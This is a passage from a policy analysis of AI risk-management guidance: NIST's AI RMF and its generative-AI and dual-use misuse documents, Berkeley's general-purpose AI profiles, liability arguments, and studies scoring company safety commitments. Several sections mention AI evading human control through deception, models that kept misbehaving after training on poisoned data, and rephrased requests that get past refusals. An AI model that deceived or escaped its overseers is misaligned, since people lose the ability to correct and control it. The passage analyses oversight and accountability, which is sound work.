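The item on bias matters for the civil-rights debate. A faulty hiring tool used by one employer harms that employer's applicants, but if most large employers license the same tool, a woman whose score it lowers for a career gap may not get an interview anywhere. In NIST's own report on bias, Schwartz and colleagues had warned that people could exploit model biases as a weapon, with catastrophic results.

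The weak part is the borrowed scale, which NIST designed for threats to an organisation's information systems. An event can be rated "high" if it causes a major financial loss or a death, so an accident that kills one person and an epidemic that kills a million could get the same rating. Barrett and colleagues partly fix this by suggesting that developers of the most general models also estimate the number of deaths, which would separate harms that differ by orders of magnitude.

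Barrett and colleagues' guidance on human rights goes further than anything NIST wrote about fairness. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's 2011 guiding principles for business. A company works through the declaration's articles and asks, for instance, how an AI system's unfair decisions could affect equal protection, or how somebody could use the system for surveillance. It then prevents or reduces the harm, checks whether its response worked, and gives the people affected a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Under the UN principles, companies should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. Members of NAIAC made a similar argument a year later, that an agency may not trade rights against benefits. Barrett and colleagues also saw a practical connection between catastrophic harm and unfairness, because disasters often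 hurt disadvantaged people most.

The last recommendations cover reporting. By the time a system goes into use, and earlier where appropriate, its developer should tell outsiders about the dangers it has found, including the features on the catastrophe list. It should describe possible misuse in general terms, without details that would help an attacker. After an incident, it should record what happened and how bad the harm was, using the categories of a public AI incident database. A duty like this would have helped the applicants in the hypothetical hiring case, but Barrett and colleagues could offer only advice, much of it qualified by "as appropriate."

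### When the firm cannot pay for the damage

Barrett and colleagues gave companies a selfish reason to follow the guidance, writing that a disaster for society could also damage the reputation, sales and legal position of the organisation that caused it. This is true, but the incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

Take a firm worth $10 billion that is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The firm can lose only what it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the firm's own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. It bears one-hundredth of the risk it creates. With the chance held at 1%, the two figures match for smaller accidents and then separate:

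| Damage | Society's expected loss | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

Suppose a safety measure costing $200 million would halve the chance of disaster, reducing society's expected loss by $5 billion and the firm's by $50 million. A firm that considered only its own finances would not pay for the measure, and it could describe that decision as a reasonable risk tolerance. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof" because a court cannot collect more than the firm has.

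Even the first two rows of the table assume that victims can prove who harmed them and recover their full losses. In the previous section's lending model, a bank that wrongly refuses applicants loses little because few of them ever learn enough to sue. An AI developer that causes a catastrophe also loses little relative to the damage, because its money runs out. The organisation choosing the limit therefore bears little of the harm in either case.

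The calculation leaves out several reasons a firm might be more careful than its finances alone would make it. Executives would have to live in the damaged society, some could face prosecution, and many presumably care about strangers. Insurance could also make the firm account for more of the loss, although no insurer could cover $1 trillion. But these are weak grounds for letting the firm set the limit alone.

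### Berkeley's profiles for general-purpose AI

The most ambitious item on the 2022 list was a separate profile for general-purpose models, the few systems on which many other products depend. In draft advice, Barrett and colleagues suggested that developers increase the computing power behind their most advanced models by no more than three times at each step, and test for unexpected abilities before the next increase. A developer aiming for 100 times the computing power would need five steps. They also suggested off-switches for data centres, possibly before training begins, and limits on a learning system's access to the live web.

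The Berkeley proposals would have companies set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. For example, a company might decide not to build an AI agent capable of physical harm if there is a substantial chance that it has the wrong goals and nobody can reliably detect or prevent this. This is more specific than the sentence in the AI RMF because it names an ability and a missing safeguard, but the company still decides what "substantial" means.

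The profile would also have the original developer assess the model and forbid dangerous uses, because the developer knows the model best. A company that builds a product on the model would assess that product, because it knows the customers.

Berkeley's researchers went on to write the profile themselves. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the AI RMF together with Berkeley's work as the most ready-made basis for managing risk from frontier models, but hard to use for setting priorities or checking that every threat was covered. NIST's cybersecurity catalogue lists about 1,000 detailed controls. No similar catalogue existed for frontier AI, and Ee and colleagues wanted one.

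The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (version 1.1, 2025) adapts the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk, for developers of general-purpose models. Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman, Nonnecke and four co-authors wrote this version, which was the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. By the time it was published, NIST had issued its own profile for generative AI, which covers some of the same systems. In February 2026 six researchers, most of them from the same team, published a 67-page profile for AI agents that make decisions on their own, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

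All of these documents are voluntary, and the Berkeley team does not think that is enough. Its Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, called for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty on developers of general-purpose models to follow them, and regulators with the authority and money to enforce them. EPIC had reached much the same conclusion about discrimination.

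### Lessons from nuclear safety

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues at the University of Connecticut, tries to strengthen the AI RMF by drawing on industries that already face rare disasters. Its closest parallel is nuclear power, because a meltdown can cause more harm than the whole industry could pay for.

They rely on research into Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Operators and officials complied with formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI company could fall into the same habit by filling in every part of a risk framework and never discussing the finding that would delay a launch. Kierans and colleagues would add six things to the next version of the AI RMF:

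- a process for documenting how staff engage with safety problems, beyond mere compliance;
- guidance on avoiding the kind of overlooking that preceded Fukushima;
- roles and procedures that prevent staff from relying too heavily on automated decisions about risk;
- detailed templates for governance that demonstrate real learning within the organisation;
- open records of trade-offs between risks, and the reasons for each choice;
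- requirements to include varied expertise and outside views.

These are good proposals for an organisation that wants to find its own mistakes. But none sets a threshold for catastrophic risk, so a developer could fully document its disagreement with the outside biologist and still proceed.

The Berkeley proposals rely on the courts and Congress for enforcement. US courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. On that reasoning, a judge might treat the AI RMF as evidence of reasonable practice even though it is voluntary. A judge might also fault the hypothetical firm for refusing to spend $200 million to avoid $5 billion of expected harm, but the victims could collect no more than $10 billion.

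Their other model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps a US nuclear operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, and that a cap on liability could persuade developers to volunteer for certification.

A cap would reduce the firm's remaining incentive. If Congress limited the firm's liability to $2 billion, its expected loss from the trillion-dollar risk would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. The bargain therefore depends on the quality of the certification. Nuclear operators, whose liability is also capped, need a government licence and have to admit inspectors.

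### Replies from the defenders and from other critics

Nobody can estimate these probabilities well. No trillion-dollar AI accident has happened, and the 1% in the example is an assumption. If the true figure were 0.01%, halving it would save society only $50 million, and the firm would be right to refuse the $200 million measure. A standards agency that picked a numerical threshold would have had very little evidence for it.

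This is a strong argument against the threshold, but it does not justify letting firms set their own tolerance. The firm bears one-hundredth of society's expected loss whether the chance is 0.01%, 1% or 10%, because the ratio depends only on the sizes of the damage and the firm. Uncertainty also gives the firm more room to choose a convenient estimate. Barrett and colleagues proposed that organisations at least record the scenarios they cannot measure and check on them regularly. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre had asked NIST for guidance on risks that nobody can measure, provided the guidance did not hold back innovation.

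In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are also wary of such estimates, but for a different reason. Engineers often multiply the failure rates of separate parts, get a tiny number and stop worrying. Suppose a model has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If a rushed release has weakened all three, the real figure could be closer to 1 in 100. The worst mistakes may therefore come from confident low estimates, which a developer under commercial pressure would like to have.

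Another reply is that a general framework must serve small organisations. NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every size and noted that smaller ones may face different challenges. A clinic that buys appointment software, for example, does not need a section on engineered pathogens. The Berkeley group's 2022 proposal already addressed this. Only a handful of developers make the most general models, and they would bear most of the burden of the special profile. Companies building on their models would use a few parts of it, and everyone else could ignore it. NIST had already written cybersecurity profiles on single problems that cut across industries, such as ransomware. The needs of small organisations therefore justify keeping detailed instructions out of the main text, but not leaving them unwritten.

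The deepest reply to the Berkeley group comes from Kroll and colleagues, who share many of its worries about weak safety practice. They reject questions about AI as "a disaster in itself" or about hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions distract from how existing systems cause harm. They cite earlier work co-written by Hendrycks as an example of the belief that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety. Their own example of harm is the hospital software that the ACLU had described to NIST. The software's developers had worried about bias and still missed it.

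The objection fits some frontier-safety work better than it fits the Berkeley guidance. Three of the four pieces of guidance that Barrett and colleagues offered NIST apply to systems already in use, and their list of catastrophes includes bias across a population and the failure of essential services. Concern about catastrophe also did not displace fairness in the AI RMF, which lists fairness as one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and mentions catastrophic risk only briefly, in the sentence on halting.

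Displacement is more plausible inside a company, where the same few people may have to test whether a chatbot will help with weapons and whether a hiring tool is biased. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior positions, rewarding employees who raise awkward doubts, and reviewing near misses honestly. Kierans and colleagues want much the same culture at companies building frontier models, and both groups cite Fukushima in support.

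## NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI and dual-use models

NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The framework's method suited systems with a known use, but people could use the new chatbots for a wide range of tasks. In July 2024, NIST responded with a final profile for generative AI and draft guidelines on deliberate misuse of the most powerful models. It revised the draft guidelines in January 2025.

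Both documents originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, and guidelines to help developers assess and manage the risks of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

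Unlike NIST's guidance, the order required developers to notify the Commerce Department about models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but that did not by itself withdraw anything NIST had published.

### What frontier-safety groups asked for

In December 2023 NIST asked the public how it should carry out the order. The most direct criticism of the AI RMF's design is in *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute objected that a developer can comply simply by documenting a serious danger and accepting it.

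The institute wanted NIST to define minimum criteria for unacceptable risk and set red lines that would stop a project. These would cover catastrophic harm as well as fraud, disinformation and sexual images of children. It also proposed that NIST itself evaluate companies and certify those that passed, a kind of check the AI RMF lacks.

In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) of GovAI asked NIST to recommend that developers publish safety policies and decide in advance which test results would halt a release. They also wanted developers to quantify risk where possible. They noted that US nuclear operators must follow detailed rules and also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 a year. A developer could similarly promise to release a model only if it raised the chance of a biological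 attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%.

That example shows that a threshold would need careful wording. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year. If the limit is 0.1% of the existing risk, the model may raise the chance to 1.001%. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points, the model may raise it to 1.1%, which is a hundred times as much added risk.

In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called for external testers to have enough access, independence, expertise and funding to do the job. They also asked NIST to recommend plans for responding to dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that would trigger a response. The dangers they listed were CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and "model autonomy", a model's ability to act without human direction. GovAI's list of severe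 risks likewise included the evasion of human control.

In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*, Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke (2024) referred NIST to the profile their Berkeley group had already written for general-purpose models. They added a warning about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model, and users can strip out its safeguards. The group wanted developers to offer controlled access first and release the parameters only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. It also raised a present-day harm to women, citing an estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99% of the people they targeted were women.

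### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered AI 600-1, applies the AI RMF's four functions to models that produce text, images and other content. NIST took comments on a draft from 29 April to 2 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, and published the final text in late July. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

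- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons;
- confabulation: false statements that a model presents confidently, often called hallucinations;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm;
- data privacy: leaks of personal information, or correct guesses about it;
- environmental impacts, mainly from the energy that training and use consume;
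- harmful bias or homogenisation: stereotypes, worse service for some groups, and outputs that are too much alike;
- human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it;
- information integrity: misinformation and organised disinformation;
- information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself;
- intellectual property, such as copying protected work;
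- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent;
- value chain and component integration: data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has vetted properly.

NIST then suggests 212 actions, grouped under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. Each action has a code and a list of the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on how much risk management an organisation needs. NIST links it to three risks, including confabulation.

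Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that summarises patients' records. NIST gives the example of a false summary that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Under GV-1.3-002, the hospital sets a minimum standard before deciding whether to launch, such as that no more than 1% of summaries may contain an invented fact. It should test the vendor's claims by proven methods, check the sources the chatbot cites, and avoid drawing conclusions from a few impressive examples. It tells doctors about the tool's limitations before they use it. After launch, it records errors and near misses, and retrains or retires a model that falls outside its limits.

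If a hospital's testers find invented facts in 15 of 500 chatbot summaries, the error rate is 3%, and the hospital should not launch the chatbot if its limit is lower than that. A hospital with a 5% limit would launch the same chatbot. Both would have followed NIST's advice, because NIST asks for a threshold but doesn't specify a number.

The profile is far more practical than the AI RMF, but it is uneven. The public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and provenance (tracing where content came from). Many of the 212 actions therefore concern watermarks and similar tools. No action under the map function has the confabulation label, so the hospital would have to work out that stage from the general framework.

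### Bias and weapons information compared

NIST treats harmful bias as something that already happens. When asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges, image generators underrepresented women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. Language models may also work less well in languages other than English. NIST treats weapons information mainly as a future danger. In the studies it cites, which tested models that developers have since replaced, language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did.

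The suggested actions differ too, and not only because there is more evidence of bias:

| | Harmful bias | CBRN information |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that carry the label | About 55 | About 30 |
| Typical methods | Benchmarks, field tests, statistical comparisons between groups, feedback from affected communities | Regular tests of capability, advice from national security specialists, filtering of training data |
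| Minimum standard for approving a launch | Label missing | Yes, but the organisation sets it |
| Plan to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable | Label missing | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Label missing | Yes |

NIST's actions for bias focus on measurement. They include comparing results for different groups and looking for data that stand in for race or sex, such as dialect, a problem that EPIC had raised with NIST in 2022. The actions that could stop a launch are labelled with other risks, so an organisation that reads only the bias actions would miss them. For weapons information, NIST says less about how to measure the danger but wants a test plan and a response policy in place before anyone develops a highly capable model.

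NIST applied the labels too carelessly for them to prove that it meant this. It labeled one action, on keeping backup copies of data and model weights, only with bias. It labeled another "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the 12 risks. NIST also lists discriminatory output among the factors to consider when ranking systems by risk, and companies are free to set a launch threshold for bias. But a compliance officer who filters the list by risk, a natural use of the labels, will find no launch threshold under bias. The action on obeying the law does have the bias label, but the laws it lists cover privacy, copyright and intellectual property, not discrimination.

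NIST moved towards both groups of critics on one point by including "algorithmic monoculture" in the profile. This occurs when many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. It is similar to the Berkeley group's concern in 2022 about a single bias affecting a large share of the population. NIST suggests that organisations consider special risk levels for algorithmic monoculture.

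### What NIST took up and what it left out

Several of the February requests have counterparts in the final profile, which suggests threat modelling, internal and outside evaluations, incident response plans, procedures for switching a system off, and staged release. The letters may have helped, although NIST's working group was already discussing testing and incidents. Some of the requests appear in weaker form. Ee and colleagues wanted standards for the independence of outside testers. NIST asks only that people who run feedback exercises such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, have no direct part in building that model, so they could still be colleagues of the people who built it.

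NIST left out the minimum criteria for unacceptable risk, the red lines and the certificate that the Future of Life Institute had proposed. It tells organisations to reconsider their risk tolerances where severe harm is occurring or "large-scale risks could occur", which adds little to the AI RMF's sentence on halting development and deployment.

The Generative AI Profile also left out loss of control. None of its 12 risks covers a system that escapes or deceives the people in charge of it, although the executive order had listed that danger and both GovAI and IAPS had asked for guidance on it. A footnote quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops just before the list of dangerous abilities.

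NIST explained that it would cover only risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. The rule is sensible for a document that thousands of ordinary businesses would read, but NIST did not apply it evenly. Its passage on weapons begins "In the future" and cites studies that found little danger at the time. Ee and colleagues had also referred NIST to some evidence on control, from research in which models trained on poisoned data kept misbehaving after further training meant to correct them. Neither this research nor the weapons studies showed the harm itself, which would be a model escaping control in the first case and enabling an attack in the second.

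### Draft guidelines on deliberate misuse

The second document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), addresses a much smaller audience. Numbered AI 800-1, it came from the agency's unit for testing frontier models, then called the US AI Safety Institute. More than 70 experts commented on this first draft, and NIST published a longer second draft on 15 January 2025. The second draft is mainly for companies that build dual-use foundation models from scratch, with shorter advice for cloud providers, app stores and others.

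The draft sets out seven objectives. The developer from the previous section, whose model gives some help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen, would work through them roughly as follows:

1. Identify the risk. Before training, the developer studies similar models already in use and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It writes a threat profile that names a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, and the tasks the model would make easier. It then estimates the likelihood and size of the harm.
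2. Plan. It decides which safeguards each dangerous capability would need, and what it will do if they turn out to be inadequate.
3. Protect the model from theft, including theft by its own staff.
4. Measure. It begins with cheap tests and moves to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers try to get the model's best performance, and a red team with relevant expertise tries to get round the safeguards.
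5. Mitigate. It puts the safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk, and considers a margin of safety in case attackers find new methods later. If the risk is still too high, it decides whether to change or delay the release.
6. Monitor. It looks for misuse after release, offers rewards to people who find flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith.
7. Disclose. It publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards.

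NIST lists records that would show whether the developer had done each of these things. Its firmest advice, under the third objective, concerns models that are safe only as long as nobody steals them. A developer should build such a model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk grows. Like the AI RMF's sentence on catastrophic risk, this advice applies to development as well as release, but its trigger is much clearer.

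NIST acknowledges the method's weaknesses. A company cannot ethically rehearse a real attack, results on one task may not predict results on another, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if somebody rephrases them. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill, so controls on laboratory supplies may matter more than the model.

The second draft covers current harms as well as future ones. It includes sexual images of children and non-consensual images of real people alongside weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's document on threats to public safety therefore covers the women in the Berkeley group's statistics.

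### Added risk or total risk

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit that leading AI companies support, welcomed the first draft but wanted it to say outright that developers should usually judge dangers such as CBRN weapons by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do. NIST had asked developers to compare a model with other tools but had not used the term. The forum gave the example of a search engine, which can also find dangerous information. Withholding a model that is no more useful to an attacker than a search engine protects nobody and deprives ordinary users of its benefits.

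NIST adopted the idea in the second draft, which applies only to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it works badly for a series of them, because NIST counts existing models among the tools that attackers already have. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each release raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully report a small added risk, even though the chance of a successful attack has grown to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1 to the tenth power). NIST does tell developers to update their estimates as the wider situation changes, but it doesn't ask anyone to calculate the cumulative increase.

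In a footnote, the forum suggested that absolute risk may suit harmful bias better than this test, because whether a system is biased at all matters more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. The hiring software from the civil-rights section, for example, selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men. If the employer's recruiters previously had a ratio of 0.5, the software reduces bias. But it still falls short of the four-fifths rule, and a rejected woman still has grounds to ask the employer to justify the result.

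NIST had taken the opposite approach in its generative AI profile. It noted that choosing a baseline for disparities between groups is hard, so it focused on examples in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. This keeps the examples beyond dispute but excludes cases like the hiring software, where a biased system replaces something worse. The industry body took a stricter view of bias than NIST on this point.

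### Safety frameworks and safety cases

GovAI wanted NIST to ask more of the few companies with the most capable models. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had released at least 180 models that had tens of billions of parameters and were trained by the method the order described. They thought few if any of these posed serious risks, and suggested that the fullest demands apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that also triggered the order's reporting duty.

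Above that line, a developer would adopt a safety framework, a published policy for keeping its models' risks at an acceptable level. The framework would rely on capability thresholds. If tests showed that a model had a specified dangerous capability, the developer could not release it without adequate safeguards.

Schuett and colleagues preferred capability thresholds to risk thresholds. In the first draft, NIST told developers to identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk and to release a model only if the risk was within their tolerance. GovAI's researchers replied that risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide a release. A company can test whether a model gives correct instructions for a laboratory procedure far more easily than it can estimate the yearly chance of an attack. The researchers would use risk thresholds mainly to choose the capability thresholds. This was more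 cautious than GovAI's position in February, when its researchers wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions directly.

The developer would also prepare a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Regulators and companies already use safety cases in nuclear energy and aviation. The developer might claim that its model, with filters in place, gives a novice no significant help in making a pathogen. It would support the claim with a trial in which novices did no better with the model than with a search engine, and with a red team's failure to get past the filters. The outside biologist who put the risk at 1 in 50 could then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that the trial lasted a week and a determined attacker has a year. The weak step would be harder to find in a list of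 completed procedures.

The second draft partly adopts both ideas. NIST replaced the instruction to name an unacceptable level of risk with one to match each expected capability to suitable safeguards, which resembles a system of capability thresholds but sets none. Developers should also record why they think their safeguards are adequate and why they judged the remaining risk acceptable, but NIST does not ask them to combine those records into one argument that an outsider could test. It mentions the international commitments behind safety frameworks only as a model for transparency reports.

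Some commenters wanted less demanding guidance. The software trade association SIIA asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where there was no technical guidance yet on how to carry them out. The AI Alliance, which had also commented on the first draft, reported that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praises the advice for other companies in the supply chain and puts risk thresholds first among the changes still needed.

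The draft does no more than the profile to address loss of control. This time NIST repeats the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, so the guidelines can cover a model because it is able to evade human control by deception. But they concern deliberate misuse by people, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. A developer whose model deceives its own operators would find the model covered but no advice on the deception. GovAI had also asked for guidance on monitoring AI agents, which pursue goals with little human instruction, but the second draft's monitoring objective does not mention agents.

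### An unfinished document

NIST appears never to have finalised AI 800-1. It took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, by which time President Trump had rescinded the order that called for the guidelines. Digital Policy Alert recorded the end of the consultation but no final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still describes the document as a draft.

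Developers can follow a draft as easily as a final text, since both are voluntary, but a final version would have been easier for a government buyer to write into a contract or for a court to accept as evidence of good practice. The profile is final, but it says much less about the most dangerous models.

Even if NIST had finished the guidelines, they would not have provided a check on developers, because NIST lets companies meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate" and treats outside auditors as helpful but not necessary.

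Because NIST set no thresholds, companies were left to set them in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the time Schuett and colleagues commented on the first draft, and another 13 developers had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025.

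## Attempts to check whether voluntary promises are kept

Civil-rights groups and frontier-safety researchers made similar predictions that companies would adopt voluntary guidance and then neglect whatever proved expensive. To test this, researchers need a promise specific enough that a breach would be clear, and some way to see what the company did. The AI RMF provides little of either because it lets adopters set their own limits and decide what, if anything, to disclose.

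NIST does not appear to have published the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness that it planned in 2023. Such an evaluation would be difficult because nobody keeps a register of adopters, and the most eager adopters may already have been careful. For example, if banks that use the framework drew fewer discrimination complaints than other banks, their managers' existing caution might explain the whole difference.

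Researchers have had more success checking narrower promises. They have scored companies on commitments made to the White House in 2023 and on the safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul in 2024. New York City has provided a test of a binding law that lets employers decide whether it covers them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments on generative AI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories agreed to:

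- test their models by red-teaming, both in-house and with outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio;
- report what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- support work on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

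In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They answered each question for all 16 companies, counting only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest. Two people answering by coin flip would agree on about 50%, so the initial scorers disagreed quite often. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments do not explain what would count as, for example, "protecting children".

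The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models automatically received full marks, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero and none getting full marks. Rewards for reporting flaws had the second-lowest average, 34%, which is odd because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

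A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise. It could keep its weights on isolated machines and vet every employee who can reach them, yet score nothing because it had not described these measures in public. It might have a good security reason for not describing them, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should let the public see how they keep them. For each security question, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

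High scores also need careful interpretation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium that NIST's AI Safety Institute had set up, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared anything about risks there. The scorers also credited a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

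The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have done so anyway to attract customers. To show an effect, researchers would need a record of what each company did before it signed, or a comparison with similar companies that never signed.

The study is of little use to anyone worried about discrimination. The title of the seventh commitment mentions research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but its text promises to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children. The scorers wrote one question for each of these four promises, so none concerns discrimination, and a company with a biased hiring tool could have earned full marks.

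Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make future commitments more precise, match them to each company's role, and ask for evidence, such as a public report six months after signing on what the company has done about each promise. These reforms would take little effort, and asking for evidence would have resolved many of the doubtful zeros.

### Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and tracks such frameworks. Because they promised to publish, the lack of a published framework after the deadline proves that a developer broke its promise.

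Twelve companies had kept this promise and six had not, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The six were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

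Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, also examined what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do. They used 65 criteria from earlier work that adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

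Their standard centers on a chain of if-then rules. A developer states the most risk it will accept, for instance as a probability of a given number of deaths. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable target for its safeguards, and explains why meeting the target keeps the risk below the limit. For example, a developer might decide that a model is dangerous once it can answer 60% of a set of expert questions about pathogens, and require filters that block 99% of harmful requests. If the model reaches 60% and the filters block only 95%, the developer pauses. An outsider who knew these numbers could tell whether the developer had kept its promise.

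The median score among the 12 companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Nine had no process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

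Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately high standard, and a young industry will score badly against practices that nuclear operators have developed over decades. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion, which was 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could do much better using practices that already exist. The figure may be a little high, though, because 16 of the 65 best answers came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a strict response that it does not expect to need.

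One of those companies was G42, from the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall and scored 90% for promising yearly external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. They also published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

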